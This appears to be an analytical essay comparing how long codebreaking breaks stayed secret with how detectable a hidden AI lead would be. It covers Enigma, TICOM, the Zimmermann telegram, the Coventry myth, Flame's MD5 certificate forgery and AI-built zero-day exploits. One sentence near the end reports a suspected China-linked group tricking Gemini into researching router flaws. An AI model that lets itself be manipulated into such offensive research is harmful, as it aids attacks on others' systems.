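The cases in the first table all became public, so they may give a poor idea of how long secrets usually last. A training trick that a company uses for years and no rival identifies would not appear in any such list. Small improvements in efficiency are especially easy to hide because they have ordinary explanations. If a company makes eight improvements that each reduce the computing it needs by a factor of 1.2, together they give

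$$1.2^8 \approx 4.3$$

That equals about sixteen months of algorithmic progress at the average rate. An outsider who noticed the company's better models or lower prices could reasonably conclude that it had bought more chips or accepted lower profits.

Such improvements often need little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. According to the paper, no known method could reliably find all such small clusters. A developer can therefore look for ideas with almost no risk of being detected, but will often need a much larger site to learn which ones are useful, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

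Sixteen months of hidden progress is a lead only if rivals have not made similar progress in that time through small improvements of their own, perhaps using different tricks. The narrow gaps between released models suggest that rivals usually keep up. But a secret state programme would not release its models, so outsiders could not make that comparison.

### Catching up and pulling ahead

Germany could have stopped the Allies from reading its messages by replacing Enigma, even without knowing how they had broken it. A government that learns of a rival's better AI has no equivalent defence. Unless it sabotages the rival's project, it can end the lead only by building an AI that is as good, which requires learning the rival's method or finding one of its own.

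Codebreakers therefore have to hide their success, but an AI developer can announce its success and keep only the method secret, as OpenAI did with Astra's proofs. Rivals still benefit from learning what is possible, but they may need months to act on it.

An AI lead could also grow without any further secret discovery if AI systems speed up AI research. Suppose that a leader is four months ahead, measured in months of progress at today's pace, and that its better models let it work 1.5 times as fast while its rival continues at the old speed. After a year its lead is

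$$4 + 12 \times (1.5 - 1) = 10$$

months of progress. If the rival instead works 1.5 times as fast, by copying published ideas and the leader's outputs, it catches up in eight months. Codebreakers had only a limited version of the first effect. Reading one message could supply a crib for another, but it did not make them much better at breaking ciphers in general.

Nobody outside the leading companies can say how strong this effect will be. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the public evidence does not settle the question. The gaps between released models show no sign of a leader pulling far ahead. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models rose only from about 3 months to 4 between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's estimate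 of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Automating AI research would also make a project easier to keep secret. Developers now need computing power and scarce experts, who may talk, resign or attract a spy's attention. If AI systems could do the research, developers would need only the computing power and a few people to maintain it.

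## What the declassified record leaves out

Historians can study only the codebreaking that somebody has revealed. British ministers quoted decrypted telegrams in Parliament, an unemployed codebreaker wrote a bestseller, journalists obtained a CIA history, and governments opened old files when they thought it safe. Alexander Cadogan, who ran the British Foreign Office during the Second World War, called intelligence the "missing dimension" of diplomatic history. The historian Alexander thinks this gap began to close in about 1974, when Ultra was disclosed. Any estimate of how often secret advantages last has to account for those that are still secret.

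### Public silence and real advantage

A government can keep a break secret from its own public long after the target has learned of it or stopped using the cipher. The table therefore gives two durations for each case, both counted from the first break. The time hidden from the target runs until the target learned of the break, outsiders rediscovered the method or the break ended, whichever came first. For Crypto AG, it runs until 1986, when customers had their first very public reason for suspicion.

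| Case | Began | Ended | Did the target know? | Public learned | Years hidden from target | Years hidden from public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese diplomatic codes (Yardley) | by 1921 | by 1936, new machine | yes, by 1931 | 1931 | 10 | 10 |
| Soviet diplomatic ciphers (Britain) | by 1927 | 1927, new ciphers | yes, 1927 | 1927 | unclear | unclear |
| Enigma | 1932 | 1945, German surrender | suspected, kept the machine | 1974 | 13 | 42 |
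| Sturgeon (Sweden) | 1940 | 1943, new keying procedures | yes, June 1942 | after the war | 2 | unclear |
| Purple | 1940 | 1945, Japan's defeat | had a warning, kept the machine | late 1945 | 5 | 5 |
| Cairo attaché's code (Italy, Germany) | 1941 | June 1942, new cipher | yes, June 1942 | after the war | under 1 | unclear |
| Naval Cypher No. 3 (Germany) | 1941 | June 1943, new cipher | yes, May 1943 | by 1970 | under 2 | up to 29 |
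| JN-25 | by 1942 | 1945, Japan's defeat | suspected, kept the code | September 1945 | 3 | 3 |
| Venona | 1943 | 1980, end of programme | yes, by 1949 | 1995 | up to 6 | 52 |
| Post-war Soviet ciphers | about 1945 | 1948, new ciphers | probably | by 2000 | up to 3 | up to 55 |
| Crypto AG | 1970 | 2018, sale of the business | some customers suspected | 2020 | 16 | 50 |
| RSA (GCHQ) | 1973 | 1977, rediscovery | no single target | 1997 | under 4 | 24 |
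| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM, NSA) | by 1974 | 1988–90, rediscovery | no single target | 1994 | 14–16 | 20 |

Ten cases have figures in both of the last two columns. The median is about 5½ years for the target and 26½ years for the public, so anyone who assumes the advantage lasted as long as the public silence will typically overestimate its length almost fivefold. Even 5½ years is probably too high, because several of the figures are upper limits.

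Enigma is the case most likely to mislead, because 29 of the 42 years that the break stayed secret came after Germany surrendered. The public learned about the JN-25 break after only three years, even though it helped win the Battle of Midway. How long a government keeps a break secret depends on what it still wants to protect, which may have little to do with how much it gained from the break.

### What governments keep back

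Governments often withhold records to protect a method. Tony Comer, GCHQ's historian from 2009 to 2020, told Lomas (2022) in *Profiles in intelligence* that British, American and other allied cryptanalysts had agreed that attacks on German rotor machines were no longer sensitive, so GCHQ could release everything about how it broke Enigma. It has also released all its intelligence reports from Japanese naval messages. But it still withholds some studies of how to break the Japanese codes, because they describe an approach that nobody has yet superseded.

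If Comer is right, some codebreaking ideas from the 1940s were still worth hiding almost eighty years later. That would be indirect evidence that a purely intellectual advance can stay useful for decades. It would also mean the open record is weakest on methods, which historians need to judge how much a break depended on ideas.

British releases vary greatly by period. According to The National Archives' *Operational Selection Policy OSP28* (2006), GCHQ had by then released nearly all its surviving records up to 16 August 1945, but from later years only the Venona material and a small set of files on communications security. Trendall's *Government renews powers for long-term withholding of public records* (2022) reports that British public records normally go to the archives after 20 years, but that ministers have exempted intelligence records since 1967. The current exemption, the Department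 for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *The Security and Intelligence Instrument* (2022), runs until the end of 2031.

GCHQ opened more post-war files for its authorised history, which John Ferris published in 2020. The National Archives lists their main subjects as Palestine in the 1940s, the confrontation between Indonesia and Malaysia in the 1960s and the Falklands War. Comer helped choose these episodes, looking for ones in which signals intelligence had made a difference and which GCHQ could safely release. According to the John O'Groat Journal's *GCHQ more open than any other British security or intelligence organisation*, Ferris could not see diplomatic intelligence from after 1945 or technical material that might still matter. Comer says the book also shows the limits of signals intelligence, but episodes chosen this way cannot show how often GCHQ succeeded.

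Some evidence of failure may not survive. GCHQ's selection policy is to keep finished intelligence reports and records of major operations, "milestones" and "causes célèbres". An unsuccessful attack on a minor cipher produces no intelligence reports and would not count as a milestone. The policy does forbid GCHQ to choose files according to whether they make it look good, and it preserves the registers of discarded files. A future historian might therefore find the title of a failed project in a register but not the file itself.

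In the United States, historical records are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an agency invokes one of nine exemptions, according to the U.S. National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*. One exemption, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), covers information whose release would "impair U.S. cryptologic systems or activities". After 50 years, an agency is supposed to withhold information only in extraordinary cases. By 2014, dozens of agencies had permission to withhold information that old, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Exemptions from 50 Year Declassification Approved* (2014). The US Mint also had an exemption for information 75 years old.

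The review process can also favour secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification and the “Crisis” in Intelligence History* describes how reviewers planned to work through a backlog of 400 million pages in 2010. They would withhold a whole document if it contained one classified word. They would check released documents twice for mistakes, but would not check whether they had withheld any by mistake. Files can also be withdrawn after release. The American Historical Association reported in 2002 that the US National Archives had withdrawn thousands of pages on early Cold War intelligence that historians had already used, including intercepted messages from 1947 to 1949.

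Historians know far more about codebreaking in the Second World War than in any later period. NSA released 1.3 million pages of wartime material in 1996, which led to a great deal of research where there had been little, according to Budiansky (2010). Walton (2019) complains in *Intelligence, U.S. Foreign Relations, and Historical Amnesia* that leading histories of the Cold War give the impression that the codebreakers "abruptly ceased their work in 1945".

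The Second World War was an unusual time for codebreaking. Armies and fleets on the move had to send enormous numbers of radio messages, and reading one could decide a battle. Wartime breaks may therefore have been more frequent and more valuable than peacetime ones, and the enemy may have been more likely to discover them because commanders acted on them.

### Survivorship bias in both directions

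Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. In codebreaking, it could make undetected breaks look either more or less common than they are.

Codebreaking successes that stayed secret for years will look more common than they were if agencies mainly publicise triumphs. A break that lasted for years leaves thousands of decrypts, along with commanders and veterans who can describe its value. A break that the target noticed after three weeks may leave one thin file, and a failed attack may leave no record.

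Codebreaking successes that the target never noticed will look too rare in the declassified record if many of them are still classified. A target that detects a break may complain in public, change its ciphers or arrest somebody, and each of these leaves evidence outside the codebreaking agency. If the target never notices, the agency may have the only record of the break, and it has a good reason to keep that record closed if the method still works.

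Imagine 100 breaks, 30 of which the targets never detected. Suppose first that half of the undetected breaks and a tenth of the detected ones become known. Historians then know of 15 undetected and 7 detected breaks, so

$$\frac{15}{15 + 7} \approx 68\%$$

of the known cases look traceless. Now suppose that only a fifth of the undetected breaks become known, but half of the detected ones do. That gives 6 undetected and 35 detected breaks, and the share falls to

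$$\frac{6}{6 + 35} \approx 15\%$$

The true share is 30% both times. If $u$ is the fraction of undetected breaks that become known and $d$ is the fraction of detected ones, then

$$\frac{\text{known undetected}}{\text{known detected}} = \frac{30}{70} \times \frac{u}{d}$$

The distortion depends only on the ratio $u/d$, which is 5 in the first example and 0.4 in the second. Declassifying more files will reduce the bias only if it brings that ratio closer to 1.

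Running the same formula backwards shows that the table is weak evidence of how often breaks go undetected. Ten cases remain after excluding the two mathematical discoveries, which had no single target, and Crypto AG, whose many customers reacted in different ways. In three of the ten (Enigma, Purple and JN-25), the target kept relying on the cipher until it lost the war. If undetected breaks are five times as likely to become known as detected ones, the true share of undetected breaks is about 8%. If they are 0.4 times as likely, it is about 52%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and ten famous cases would be a small sample even if chosen at random.

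I suspect that the public record of codebreaking is less complete for the decades after the Second World War than for the war itself. The Allies won, captured many of their enemies' files and eventually opened most of their own, so a break that had long gone undetected had a good chance of becoming known. Since then, the public has mostly learned of breaks that were exposed by spies, defectors or journalists. The post-war record therefore probably understates how many breaks went undetected, though we can't tell from it by how much.

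### False messages and interested witnesses

A target that discovers a break can keep using the cipher to send false messages instead of changing it. The codebreakers' files would then describe a long, undetected success, and only the target's files would reveal the deception. If this happened in one of the three cases the table counts as undetected, the undetected share would drop from 30% to 20%.

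Targets probably seldom use ciphers they know are broken to deceive the enemy, because they would have to keep sending a good deal of true information. Otherwise the enemy could detect the deception by comparing decrypts with what it sees of ships and armies. The Soviet Union had an excellent opportunity for such a deception in 1948, if William Weisband had by then told it which of its ciphers the Americans could read. It replaced those ciphers, which suggests that it valued secure communications more than a chance to mislead Washington. To rule out a deception, a historian would have to compare the decrypts with the orders the target carried out, but few archives are open on both sides.

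Memoirs and official histories pose a different problem, because their authors usually have something to gain. Yardley needed money, German specialists blamed their superiors, and the CIA and BND wanted credit for Crypto AG. Comer acknowledges that GCHQ's director hoped a well-told history would help show that the agency was trustworthy and that its work made a difference. GCHQ sped up this effort after Edward Snowden's leaks.

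Yet Comer spent years fighting what he calls the "Bletchley Myth", the story that a few eccentric boffins, rather than an organisation of thousands, broke Enigma and so helped win the war. He says he failed, and that versions of the myth have since appeared under GCHQ's own name.

Internal histories are not neutral either, even though their writers did not expect the public to read them. Nigel de Grey, a veteran of British codebreaking in both world wars, drafted the most important history of the wartime organisation. Frank Birch, who headed the historical section, covered the draft with insulting comments. Both men died before either finished a final version.

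### TICOM, a less selective sample

The Allies came close to collecting an unbiased sample in 1945, when they captured much of Germany's codebreaking establishment. They called the project TICOM, after the Target Intelligence Committee that ran it. The original plan was for codebreakers to parachute into Berlin with an airborne division and seize the German agencies' headquarters. As Germany collapsed, the committee instead sent six teams in behind the advancing armies. They returned with about 4,000 documents weighing five tons. One team supervised divers who recovered the archive of the armed forces' cipher bureau from a Bavarian lake. Rezabek's *TICOM and the Search for OKW/Chi* describes the months it took to find that archive.

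The Americans needed this material because they did not know which of their own ciphers had failed. According to the Army Security Agency's nine-volume summary of the results, *European Axis Signal Intelligence in World War II* (1946), American cryptographers had previously judged this from conjecture, prisoners' statements and what they could infer from breaking German systems. Even the United States, one of the best codebreaking powers in the world, could not tell from its own side how much the enemy was reading, so Germany and Japan were not unusual in failing to notice that their ciphers had been broken.

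The captured files covered failures as well as successes. For American systems, including one shared with Britain, the study found the following:

| System | What German codebreakers could read |
|---|---|
| SIGABA and other high-level army and navy machines | nothing |
| One army and one navy strip cipher | messages from short periods |
| M-209, a portable field machine | 10–30% of intercepts, usually too late |
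| M-94 and several simple battlefield codes | almost everything |
| Naval Cypher No. 3 | almost everything, late 1941 to mid-1943 |
| Two State Department strip ciphers | some messages, probably too late to matter much |

The fuller list of German successes shows that Germany mostly read America's less important secrets. Popular histories could suggest otherwise because they concentrate on Naval Cypher No. 3 and the Cairo attaché's code. Some of the successes took ingenuity. The Germans solved the M-94 by mathematics alone, and later found a US Army manual in a Berlin library with a complete description of the device.

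According to Rezabek's *TICOM* (2012), the study's country-by-country chart lists about 925 cipher systems of 47 countries that the Germans attacked. They included 118 Soviet, 82 British and 37 American systems. The total is probably too high, because the compilers sometimes could not tell whether two reports concerned the same system and entered it twice. Even so, the few famous cases are clearly a tiny fraction of what Germany alone tried to break.

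TICOM also uncovered a German success that most histories of codebreaking leave out. The German Foreign Office read all of Italy's major diplomatic codes from 1935 until late 1942, although Italy was an ally for much of that time. That is seven years, longer than Britain read Enigma during the war. Rezabek does not say whether Italy suspected anything, so the case cannot yet be counted as detected or undetected.

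In 1945 the teams learned from captured staff of the German Foreign Office's codebreaking section about an agency that Allied intelligence had never heard of. Hermann Göring had founded this "Research Bureau" in 1933 to intercept messages for the Nazi leadership, and by the war it had about a thousand telephone taps. It had an uninformative name and operated under cover of the Air Ministry. Germany had hidden a whole organisation for twelve years, which is harder than hiding what a known one has achieved.

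TICOM's sample still has gaps. German staff burned many records before the teams arrived. TICOM interrogators made some prisoners write long accounts from memory as "homework", and some prisoners were anxious to seem useful so that the Allies would not hand them to the Soviet Union. Many of the 122 French systems on the chart were ones the Germans had captured after France's defeat in 1940, so the number of broken systems is a poor measure of how many breaks came from ideas rather than captured material.

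This unusually complete record would best correct the bias, but the United States kept it secret for much longer than Magic. In 1992 NSA's director extended its classification until 2012, though the agency released the nine volumes between 1998 and 2009. NSA (2016) then announced a final transfer of more than 29,000 pages. According to Rezabek, the delay occurred because the study showed which smaller countries had weak ciphers, and Britain and the United States wanted to keep reading those ciphers after the war.

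### Other ways to reduce the bias

A historian could start by listing every cipher that one country used over a fixed period, before finding out which ones its enemies broke. For each cipher, the historian would record whether anyone attacked it, whether the attack worked, how long it lasted and whether the users noticed. This requires files from both sides, since users who suspected a break would have recorded it in their own files, not the attacker's. Germany from 1939 to 1945 is probably the best candidate, because the Allies captured many German records and have released most of their own. Japan would be much harder, because its forces burned so many of their records.

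The complete archive of one codebreaking agency would be better still for measuring how often attacks fail, especially if it covered peacetime. GCHQ's would be a good choice, but it would be hard to use even with full access. Many of its boxes are indexed only by file, so finding anything in them requires knowing how staff named files at the time. GCHQ's classified internal history stops in the early 1970s. When Comer retired, he had drafted at most a fifth of the next volume, which was to cover 1974 to 1991. He says nobody has written down how GCHQ chose its targets and analysed their messages in the last two decades of the Cold War.

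## Reading messages compared with using AI

Passive decryption leaves the target's messages unaltered. Unless a spy or the codebreakers' buildings expose the break, the target can detect it only from how the codebreakers' side uses the results.

This can be stated exactly. Let $D$ be whether a rival can read the cipher, $A$ what the rival does, and $O$ what the target observes. For passive decryption,

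$$\Pr(O \mid A, D) = \Pr(O \mid A)$$

A rival's ability to read the target's messages affects what the target sees only by changing how the rival acts. If the rival reads every message but acts as it would have anyway, the target gets no evidence of the reading, however long it continues.

An active capability is different because its owner can benefit from it only by doing something that others can observe, which changes $O$. Many uses of AI are like this. A company has to sell a better product to earn anything from it, and a new weapon destroys nothing until somebody fires it.

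### A second copy from Mexico

In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed that Mexico ally with Germany if the United States entered the First World War. Germany would help Mexico reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. According to *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in an NSA journal, Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cable on the first day of the war, so Berlin gave the coded text to the American ambassador, who forwarded it to Washington without knowing what it said. Room 40, the codebreaking office of the British Admiralty, intercepted the telegram and solved most of it.

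The telegram could bring the United States into the war, but publishing it would show Germany that Britain had broken its code and show the Americans that Britain was reading their cables. The British text also had gaps, which might make it look like a forgery.

Britain's director of naval intelligence, William Hall, got round all three problems. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the telegram to Mexico City in an older code because the embassy there lacked the new one. Hall obtained that copy through a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office. Room 40 had recovered most of the older code, so it could fill the gaps. The copy also had a new date and heading, which would lead anyone who studied the published text to look for a leak in the Americas.

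Britain held the telegram for more than two weeks, hoping that German submarine warfare would bring the United States into the war without it, and gave it to the Americans on 22 February. President Wilson's government then got the coded original from the telegraph company Western Union and sent it to London, where an American official deciphered it with keys from Room 40, so Wilson could truthfully say that his own people had obtained the text. Some Americans still thought it was a fake until Zimmermann admitted writing it, according to the UK government's *The Zimmermann Telegram and Room 40* (2017).

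German investigators reported on 4 April, two days before the United States declared war. The published text was dated 19 January, when the embassy in Washington forwarded it, rather than the earlier date when it left Berlin, so they inferred that the Americans could not read the new code. They concluded that the older code was secure too. The published text had no gaps, even in "Arizona", which took four code groups to spell, and they doubted that codebreakers could have recovered so much. They also thought that if the Americans had broken the older code, they would have printed the serial number and the instruction to acknowledge receipt, to prove that the telegram was genuine, and would have published other secrets that Germany had sent in that code.

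The investigators decided that treason was more likely. Twelve officials at the Washington embassy had access to the filing cabinet that held the deciphered text. The US secretary of state had also refused to explain how he got the telegram, saying that lives might be in danger. The investigators took this as a sign he was protecting a traitor, but it was part of the cover story. Their main error was to assume that an enemy who could read a code would reveal everything it had read.

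The British had been prepared to "sacrifice" the older code, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*. The German report suggests they may not have needed to.

### When to use a secret

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod groups broken codes with spies, double agents and new weapons. All of them can surprise an opponent, but using one usually risks revealing it, so the owner has to decide whether the current occasion is important enough to justify the risk.

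Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted this idea to attacks on computers. They call the chance that a secret survives a year of use its Stealth, $S$, and the chance that it survives a year without use its Persistence, $P$. The owner sets a threshold $T$ and uses the secret only when the stakes $s$ are at least that high. If $G(T)$ is the average gain from each use, and a gain next year is worth $w$ times as much as one today, the secret is worth

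$$V = \frac{\Pr(s \ge T)\,G(T)}{(1 - wP) + \Pr(s \ge T)\,w(P - S)}$$

In their basic example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and $w$ is 0.9. If $P$ is 0.8 and $S$ is 0.4, the best threshold is 3. The owner then acts in four years out of six and gains an average of 4.5 each time, or 3 per year overall, so the secret is worth 3/0.52, or about 5.8. If $S$ rises to 0.7, the best threshold falls to 1 and the value rises to about 9.5.

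For codebreakers, "use" means acting on a message, since reading it does not risk exposing their secret. A cover story raises $S$, so the cover flights that protected Ultra also let commanders act on less important messages.

Rare but very important events have the opposite effect. If the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 and the other figures keep their original values, the best threshold is 8, so the owner acts in only three years out of six. The Zimmermann telegram was clearly above any sensible threshold. Britain's two-week wait also made sense, since the Americans might have entered the war without the telegram.

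A government sometimes gains by revealing what it has intercepted. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to expose Moscow's lies. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest that the United States could risk this because the ability to intercept such voice messages was not unique and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures. In the journal article *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue more generally that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they may be able to replace it and doubt that the adversary can counter it.

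### The Coventry story

The best-known story of a government sacrificing lives to protect a secret is false. German bombers killed 507 civilians in Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940. In the story, Winston Churchill knew from Enigma decrypts that the city was the target and left it undefended to protect Ultra.

The Coventry story comes from three books published between 1974 and 1976, including Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*. In *Myth*, McIver (2002) points out that the books contradict one another. Winterbotham, who wrote from memory, said the name Coventry arrived a few hours before the raid, while another author said Churchill knew two days ahead.

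The decrypts revealed that a large raid called Moonlight Sonata was coming, but not where. Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, lists the five targets that air intelligence suggested on 12 November, all in or near London or on the Kent and Essex coasts. Churchill was leaving for the country on the afternoon of the raid when he read the latest report. He turned back because he expected an attack on London, and spent the night on the Air Ministry roof waiting for it.

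McIver writes that another decrypt, early on 12 November, did mention a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham, but nothing in it connected that raid with Moonlight Sonata. The British had the name of the city but missed its significance, an ordinary intelligence failure.

When German radio beams finally revealed the target, the Air Ministry sent eight bombers to attack the airfields it expected the raiders to use. It also put a hundred fighters in the air and called in fire engines from a wide area. These measures posed little danger to Ultra, since the Germans could attribute them to the detection of the beams. Churchill's private secretary John Colville wrote in his diary that afternoon that the Air Ministry could not determine the destination. He later recalled that "no dilemma arose".

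McIver and Gilbert both wrote for a magazine devoted to Churchill's memory, but they rely on Air Ministry files and diaries from the time. N. E. Evans, in a 1976 article quoted in Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?*, also found that Ultra gave notice of a large raid but nothing more.

Commanders sometimes had to leave a target alone to protect Ultra. But anyone who takes Coventry as typical will overestimate how much the Allies lost by keeping Ultra secret, and so underestimate how much they could gain from it without revealing it.

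### What Flame left behind

Flame was spying software that researchers discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran. It recorded keystrokes, conversations and screens, and had been active since at least 2010. Experts were nearly certain that a state had made it, and the *Washington Post* reported that it was a joint American and Israeli project. Flame also depended on a cryptographic break, but its makers used it for forgery.

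Windows computers accept an update only if it carries a signature that leads back to Microsoft. To save effort, a signer signs only a document's hash, or fingerprint. One of Microsoft's licensing services still used an old hash function called MD5, although researchers had shown in 2004 how to make two files with the same MD5 hash. Flame's makers exploited this in four steps:

1. They prepared two certificates, one harmless and one that could approve software, and added carefully calculated blocks of data until both had the same hash.
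2. They got Microsoft's service to sign the harmless one.
3. They copied the signature to the other certificate, where it was equally valid.
4. On a network that Flame had already infected, it posed as the Windows update service and sent other computers a copy of itself with an apparently genuine signature.

The forged certificate therefore had to be on the victims' computers, where investigators found it. The harmless one is lost, but Marc Stevens (2013) reconstructed the relevant part of it by guessing how the two files differed and checking whether those differences would cancel out inside MD5. Stevens had developed the published version of this attack, and at first he assumed that Flame's makers had used it. The reconstructed blocks showed that they had used an unpublished variant.

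Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, went on to estimate what each forgery attempt had cost. Their closest match needed about $2^{49.3}$ MD5 calculations, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. To finish an attempt in three days, the makers would have needed

$$\frac{40{,}000}{3 \times 24} \approx 560$$

cores, which a university group could have afforded. The best published attack needed only about $2^{44.55}$ calculations, so it was some 27 times cheaper.

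The first announcement by CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, credited the makers with world-class cryptanalysis. The later analysis found expertise but no sign of superior techniques. An anonymous reviewer inferred that the makers had limited computing power, since they would not have needed a clever attack if they could have run a general search of $2^{64.85}$ calculations.

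Outsiders learned all this from one certificate, which they could not have done from a message that an enemy had only read. A forger has to give the target something that passes the target's checks, and the target can keep it, study it and ask the supposed signer about it. The evidence also gets stronger as analysts improve. Flame's makers seem not to have tried to disguise their method, perhaps because nobody had yet publicly shown that a single certificate could reveal it.

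Some forgeries would reveal less. If an attacker works out somebody's private key, as Claude's attack on the HAWK scheme would allow, the forged signatures look exactly like genuine ones. The owner may still discover a signature on something they never signed, but will probably suspect that a thief copied the key. Forging creates evidence, but somebody has to find it and know what to look for, and Flame went unnoticed for at least two years.

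### Which uses of AI a rival could see

Some possible uses of AI resemble reading messages, some resemble forging them, and others are more public than either. The table grades six uses, assuming the rival has no spy inside the project.

| Use of AI | What a rival could observe | How visible |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing intelligence | decisions based on the results | very low |
| Finding weaknesses in ciphers | decisions, if the owner only reads; forged objects, if it forges | very low to medium |
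| Speeding up internal research | data centres, hiring, gaps in publication | low until deployment |
| Cyber operations | malicious code, damage, unusual network traffic | medium |
| New weapons | tests, factories, training, use | medium to high |
| Commercial products | the product and its price | very high |

Analysing intelligence is the use of AI most similar to passive decryption. Like the card indexes in Bletchley Park's Hut 3, better AI could help a government connect scattered facts in the intercepts, photographs and public documents it already has. A rival would see no sign of this unless the government started making surprisingly good decisions.

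Looking for weaknesses in ciphers is just as hard to detect, though outsiders sometimes notice when nothing is published. Birch (2026) remarked in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* on 22 October that a list of 376 mathematical papers from OpenAI contained no cryptography. Birch asked why anyone who could break an important cipher would announce it, and called this the "Zimmermann telegram" problem. But Birch also concluded from published work that nothing in widespread use had been broken. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI may already have found the weaknesses they confirmed six weeks later. The lack of cryptography papers was a reason to be suspicious, but it could not show whether anyone had found a weakness.

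Cyber operations leave code on other people's machines, but a careful attacker can delay discovery. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Axelrod and Iliev, it sped some of them up in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it avoided detection for 17 months. Its makers made the sabotage look like mechanical failure, much as the Allies passed off codebreaking successes as lucky sightings by patrol aircraft. An Iranian attack that reached 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, however, was noticed at once. An active capability can therefore be hard to detect, but its owner has to work to hide each use.

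A weapon design can stay hidden on a computer, but an army usually has to test the weapon, build it in quantity and train people to use it. Secrecy also matters less for most weapons than for a broken cipher. Green and Long note that a new tank or missile still works after an opponent learns about it. Commercial products are the most visible because rivals can buy them. AI companies' plans for new models have also often leaked before release.

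### Research that stays inside

A developer could keep its best models for its own researchers and use them only to build better ones. While this lasted, the project could be about as hard to detect as Bletchley Park was, which weakens the contrast between AI and codebreaking.

One objection is that an unused advantage neither deters adversaries nor wins anything. This is largely right about deterrence. Green and Long compare a concealed capability to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which cannot deter an attack because its owners have kept it secret. Claiming to have a secret capability may not help, because the adversary may not believe the claim, and demonstrating the capability may show the adversary how to counter it.

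A state can sometimes prove that something works without revealing how. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. When OpenAI announced Astra's proofs, it likewise showed that Astra worked without revealing how.

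An advantage can be useful while it stays hidden. Ultra helped to win battles while Germany went on trusting Enigma, and a government could use AI to analyse intelligence in the same way. A developer could also save up its discoveries and deploy many of them together. Its rivals would then see the effects, but perhaps too late to respond. The amount of warning depends on how much of its lead the developer can build before it has to show anything.

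Axelrod and Iliev's formula helps to show when waiting would make sense. Codebreakers often wait because acting on a decrypt may lead the target to change its cipher, so $S$ is well below $P$. An AI developer's rivals cannot end its lead just by learning about it. If showing the results does not shorten the lead at all, $S$ equals $P$ and the formula becomes

$$V = \frac{\Pr(s \ge T)\,G(T)}{1 - wP}$$

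The threshold now affects only the top line, which is largest when the developer uses its lead at every opportunity, because waiting would just give rivals time to catch up.

That conclusion could change if rivals who see the results sabotage the project or copy the idea, which would push $S$ back below $P$. The formula also assumes that the secret does not improve while its owner waits. If AI research speeds itself up, a developer might gain more from another six months of secret work than from any use of its present models. Secrecy is therefore most worrying when the lead is still growing and the developer can afford to go without the revenue.

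### Recognising AI as the cause

A rival that sees an effect still has to work out what produced it. In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes clues in the code, including textbook formatting, explanatory notes of a kind common in training data and a severity score that the AI had made up. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped but did not identify the model, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026).

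These clues were much weaker than the blocks in Flame's certificate. Flame's attack could not have worked without blocks of that kind, whereas the criminals could have deleted the notes and the made-up score without affecting their exploit. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks there are probably many more AI-built exploits for each one that investigators can trace.

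Google can also see how attackers use its own models. For example, it reported that a group with suspected links to China had tricked Gemini into researching flaws in router software. A state that ran a private model on its own computers would leave no such record with an outside company.

The number and speed of attacks might be better evidence of AI use than the style of the code, since a careful attacker can edit code but still needs many exploits for a large campaign. A sudden increase could also mean that the attacker had hired more people or bought exploits. Axelrod and Iliev describe a flourishing market for them.

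An attacker who used AI would not necessarily have a secret lead in it. The criminals in Google's report may have used a model that anyone could buy. To infer a hidden lead, an analyst would need to find something that no available model could do, even with expert help and a large budget, and rule out that a team of talented people did it without AI. That last step is hard. Flame's unpublished attack, for example, looked like the work of a very advanced programme until researchers calculated that the public method was better.
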